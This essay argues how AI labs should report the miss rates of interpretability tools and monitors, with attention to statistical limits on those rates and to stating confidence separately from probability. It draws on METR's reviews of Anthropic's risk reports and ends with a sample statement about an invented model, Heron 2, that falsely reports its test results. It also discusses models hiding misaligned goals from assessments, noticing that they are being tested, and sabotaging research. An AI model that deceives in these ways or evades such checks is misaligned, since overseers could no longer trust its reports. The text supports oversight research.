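Labs should report each finding alongside the result of running the same method on a control that lacks what the method is meant to detect. For an explanation of a circuit or feature, the control is a copy of the model with random weights. For a tool that flags flaws, the controls are models without those flaws, and the lab should report the number of false alarms.

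The lab should also report how well the best simpler method did with the same time and information, because any tool looks good in a weak comparison. In AuditBench, the most successful auditing tool didn't read activations.

It also helps to know which flaws each method caught. Suppose a lab plants 30 flaws. A language model that reads only transcripts finds 20 of them, the interpretability tool finds 21, and together they find 25. The tool therefore caught 5 of the 10 flaws that the transcript reader missed. Its overall miss rate is 30 per cent, but its 50 per cent miss rate on those 10 flaws is more relevant to a lab that already reads transcripts.

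Any miss rate from a small test needs an upper limit. If a tool's true miss rate is m, its chance of finding all n planted flaws is (1 − m)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit is the value of m for which that chance is only 5 per cent. For 30 planted flaws:

(1 − m)³⁰ = 0.05, so m ≈ 0.095

A tool that finds all 30 flaws in a test could still miss nearly one flaw in ten. When a tool misses none of n flaws, the statistical rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper limit on its miss rate at about 3/n, or 10 per cent for 30 flaws. The rule works because ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and ln(1 − m) is close to −m when the miss rate m is small. A single miss out of 30 raises the limit to about 15 per cent, and three misses raise it to about 24 per cent.

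The rule also applies to the sample of coding sessions. Even if the tool never misses a problem, finding none in 4,000 random sessions is compatible with a problem in 3 out of every 4,000, or 150 of the 200,000 sessions.

All these limits assume that the tests are independent. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 planted behaviours. If each model were a separate test, a tool that found the behaviour in all 56 would have an upper limit of about 5 per cent on its miss rate. If the tool's results were always the same for models with the same behaviour, there would in effect be only 14 tests, and the limit would be about 19 per cent. A lab should therefore report how many different behaviours it planted and in how many models.

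Natural failures, meaning flaws that nobody planted, are scarcer. Anthropic's wide search found all four known incidents, which was a sensible check. But that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53 per cent, and the company knew about all four before it widened the search.

Labs could build up better evidence of how well their interpretability tools work by recording what the tools flagged before each release and locking the record. When users or staff later discovered a flaw in that model, the lab would check whether the tools had flagged it. Because the record was locked before the discovery, nobody could have adjusted the tools to find that flaw. Behavioural tests would also have missed it, so these are the cases where a lab most needs the tools to work. This method doesn't count flaws that are never discovered, so the true miss rate could be higher.

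### Keeping probability apart from confidence

Two labs might each put the chance of a hidden flaw at 2 per cent. One has tested its tool on hundreds of planted flaws and dozens of natural ones, and the other relies on its researchers' judgement. The second lab's estimate could change a lot after one surprising result, but a reader who sees only the 2 per cent wouldn't know that.

US intelligence agencies have faced the same problem. *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is. Confidence is how good the basis for that judgement is, including the amount and quality of the evidence and the analysts' understanding of the subject. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University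 reports that senior officials' questions had shown they were confused by assessments that combined the two.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, makes a similar distinction. It rates confidence from very low to very high, based on the evidence and how much experts agree, and normally uses likelihood terms only when confidence is high. Labs have to make release decisions even when the evidence is poor, so the intelligence approach, which allows a probability with low confidence, suits them better.

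Both organisations tie likelihood words to numbers, but not to the same ones:

| Phrase | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Below 33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Below 10% |
| Lowest category | 1–5% ("almost no chance") | Below 1% ("exceptionally unlikely") |

These categories are too coarse for severe AI risks. An intelligence report would describe a 4 per cent chance that a model is sabotaging its developer's research as "almost no chance", but few people would find it reassuring. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described severe misalignment that appears in most situations as "very unlikely", which an intelligence analyst would take to mean 5 to 20 per cent. The report supports this claim with four other claims, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". If Anthropic gave numbers for the four and said whether they could all be wrong for the same reason,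 readers could check how they combine.

Expressions of confidence can be ambiguous. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals. This could mean that they thought it about 70 per cent likely, or that their evidence was of moderate quality.

A lab should therefore give the probability as a number with a range, and rate its confidence in a separate sentence. According to the National Intelligence University, US agencies base confidence mainly on the quality of their sources. Some also consider how many assumptions the analysts made, how hard the question was and whether someone might be deceiving them. For an interpretability finding, the most important assumption is usually that natural flaws resemble planted ones, and the possible deceiver is the model. A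 lab could use a scale like this:

| Confidence | How the lab has tested the tool |
|---|---|
| Low | On planted flaws only, or on fewer than 30 natural failures |
| Moderate | On at least 30 natural failures of the kind in question |
| High | As above, and an outside team has repeated the test and included models trained to evade the tool |

The cut-offs are arbitrary, though 30 is roughly the number a lab needs to bring the upper limit down to 10 per cent. On this scale, few if any current findings about hidden misalignment would rate above "low".

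### Two rules for decisions

Columbia's managers heard that the analysis was uncertain and went ahead anyway, so good wording wouldn't have been enough. A lab also needs rules about what an interpretability finding can change.

**Labs should rerun the safety case without the interpretability evidence.** METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) asked Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it were wrong. Removing evidence from the case is a simple way to find it. In the earlier example with a 40 per cent miss rate, a clean reading lowered the risk from 5 to 2.2 per cent. If the lab's limit were 3 per cent, approval would depend entirely on the reading, and the case would fail if the true miss rate were above about 56 per cent.

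When the lab reruns its risk estimate, it should delete only the readings that lowered the estimate. Deleting a reading that raised it, like the one that made Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour less reassuring, would make a model look safer than it is. The lab should also undo the readings' indirect effects. If it ran fewer behavioural tests because a reading showed no problem, it should count the missing tests as a gap in the rerun.

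If the case for releasing a model holds without the interpretability finding, overconfidence in the tool can't have justified the release. If it doesn't, the lab can still go ahead, but the people who approve the release should know that they are relying on the tool's miss rate being low.

**A lab should not loosen another safeguard because of an interpretability finding until the tool has met a required miss rate on natural failures.** The lab should write down that rate before it runs the test, so that it can't settle for whatever result it gets. A reasonable minimum is that, among the flaws the remaining safeguards let through, the tool misses no more than the safeguard it would replace. To check this, the lab should use the upper limit of the tool's estimated miss rate, not the observed rate.

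To show that a tool's miss rate is below 10 per cent, a lab would need the tool to catch about 30 natural failures in a row, which could take years for rare flaws. In the meantime, the lab could still drop a safeguard for other reasons, such as evidence that the safeguard never worked, but it would have to make that argument without the interpretability result.

### What outside reviewers have asked for

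METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best public record of what experienced outsiders find missing from a lab's argument that a model is safe. Interpretability is a small part of that argument, but many of METR's requests apply to it directly.

In the 2025 review, METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low. But it objected that Anthropic hadn't said how complex a task had to be when it claimed the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks. METR suggested stating the claim in terms of how long a task would take. Labs could likewise state how well hidden a flaw would have to be for an interpretability tool to miss it.

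The review also led to changes. An earlier draft listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9, some of them new. METR had also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, because its own conclusions depended on them. Bowman and colleagues say that METR and Anthropic's internal reviewers both accepted the level of risk but doubted parts of the argument. They called their document a risk report instead of a safety case because they weren't claiming to have met a risk level set in advance.

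METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which included interpretability investigations, had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. But METR was uncertain about Anthropic's further claim that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment, and thought the evidence didn't add up to strong support. Anthropic needs that claim to infer from the lack of evidence that the model probably has no such goals.

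METR's main disagreement was about the assessment's sensitivity, meaning how reliably it would catch misbehaviour. Opus 4.6 may have realised that some of the tests were tests, and the assessment missed some mild misbehaviour that turned up elsewhere. METR also pointed out that Anthropic never said how much or what kind of misaligned behaviour would have counted against its conclusion. Without such a standard, a lab can explain away each bad result.

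METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A lab that wants assurance before release doesn't have that evidence.

METR (2026) later published an original and an updated review of the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version to reflect the changes the update anticipated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A lab and a reviewer can thus agree about the current risk and still disagree about whether a model has crossed a warning threshold.

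METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an outside assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains how to analyse a developer's internal incidents and whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. Those incidents are natural failures, so the same analysis could supply cases for measuring an interpretability tool's miss rate.

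Outside assessors' access has improved. According to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors in October 2026, and it has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. But the company can still remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its main conclusions and published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

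Labs would rarely need to redact the counts in an interpretability report, because a result such as "the tool found 21 of 30 planted flaws" reveals little about how a company trains its models. A reviewer with inside access could check the count, confirm that the lab had planted the flaws fairly, and compare the readings the lab had filed with flaws that people found later.

### A sample statement

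Suppose an invented lab is about to release a model called Heron 2 and wants to know whether it knowingly gives false reports of test results. An overconfident statement might read:

> Interpretability analysis confirms that Heron 2 reports its test results honestly. Our tool, which detects most planted deception, found no sign of false reporting in thousands of coding sessions.

A statement that follows the standard would be longer:

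> We found no sign that Heron 2 knowingly gives false test reports within the sample we examined. We chose 4,000 coding sessions at random from 200,000 and read 50 activations in each, at only one of the model's 80 layers. That is about one activation in 10,000 at that layer. We used an NLA, which sometimes invents details. In tests on 30 different planted flaws, it missed 30 per cent, and the true rate could be as high as 47 per cent. It found 21 of the flaws, a language model that read only the transcripts found 20, and the two together found 25. The NLA also raised false alarms on 2 of 40 sound models. Eight of our earlier model versions turned out after release to give false test reports, and the NLA readings we had filed before release flagged only three of them. The miss rate on these natural failures is therefore 63 per cent and could be as high as 89 per cent. We estimate a 3 per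 cent chance that Heron 2 has this flaw, with a range of 2 to 5 per cent, down from 5 per cent before the reading. Our confidence in this estimate is low because we have only eight natural failures and we assume that Heron 2 would hide the flaw no better than those models did. Our estimate for the previous model was 1 per cent. The new one is higher because we now count natural failures, not because we have seen worse behaviour. We would approve the release even without the NLA finding, because a separate system reruns every test that the model reports. We have not loosened any safeguard because of this finding, and one confirmed false report would make us reopen the decision.

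The second sentence of the overconfident version is true. The tool detected most of the planted flaws and found nothing in thousands of sessions. But the sentence omits that reading transcripts works almost as well, that the tool missed most of the natural failures, and that finding nothing lowered the estimate by only about two percentage points.

The 3 per cent comes from the same formula as the earlier examples, using the miss rate on natural failures and the false-alarm rate of 2 in 40. The low end of the range uses the miss rate on planted failures, and the high end uses the upper limit of the miss rate on natural failures. The range doesn't account for uncertainty in the original 5 per cent, which a full safety case would have to justify separately.

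Several other parts of the statement follow ICD 203, in which ODNI asks analysts to state their main message first, mark their assumptions, explain changes from earlier judgements, and name the signs that would change their minds.

### Objections

Staff could end up copying the last statement and changing only the numbers. ODNI evidently worries about this too, since its directive warns against boilerplate when analysts explain how a judgement has changed. The directive also requires agencies to review samples of their finished work. A lab could go further and score its old statements against what it later found. If it had given each of twenty models a 3 per cent chance of having some flaw and four turned out to have it, the estimates were too low.

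A bigger danger is that a lab abandons its rules when they become burdensome. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. He reports that Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A lab could drop the rule about loosening safeguards in the same way. Publishing the rule would at least make any change visible, and a regulator or outside reviewer could insist on it.

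These two rules need not delay useful monitors, because neither stops a lab from adding one. Google could have used its probes for cyberattack requests from the first day, as long as it kept its other protections. The delay would come when a lab wanted to save money by running a more expensive monitor on less traffic. For cyberattack requests, real cases are common enough that a lab could run both monitors side by side and measure the miss rate fairly quickly. For hidden misalignment, the wait would be much longer. A lab might waste a lot of money on a safeguard it no longer needed, but that would be easier to reverse than a release that went wrong.

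Some findings don't need the full set of tests. When researchers used an NLA to look for the cause of Claude's Russian answers, they could check the lead against the training data, so the NLA's miss rate hardly mattered. A lab could require only a coverage statement for leads that can be checked this way, and require the full set for findings that lower an estimate of risk.

Precise numbers can mislead. "3 per cent" looks like a measurement, but it depends on a guess about the starting risk and on only eight natural failures. A manager may remember the number and forget the range. A lower figure can also allow more risk-taking, as happened with JPMorgan's new risk model. Rounding helps, and so do counts such as "three of eight", which show how small the test was.

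A phrase like "very unlikely" is still a guess but hides it, so the person who wrote it and the person who approves the release can have different numbers in mind. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

Labs could also manipulate their reported miss rates by planting flaws that are easy to find. It would be safer to have an outside team plant the flaws and keep the method secret from the tool's developers. *The Singapore Consensus* lists secure infrastructure for such audits among its research priorities. This infrastructure would let outsiders test a model thoroughly without exposing it to theft.
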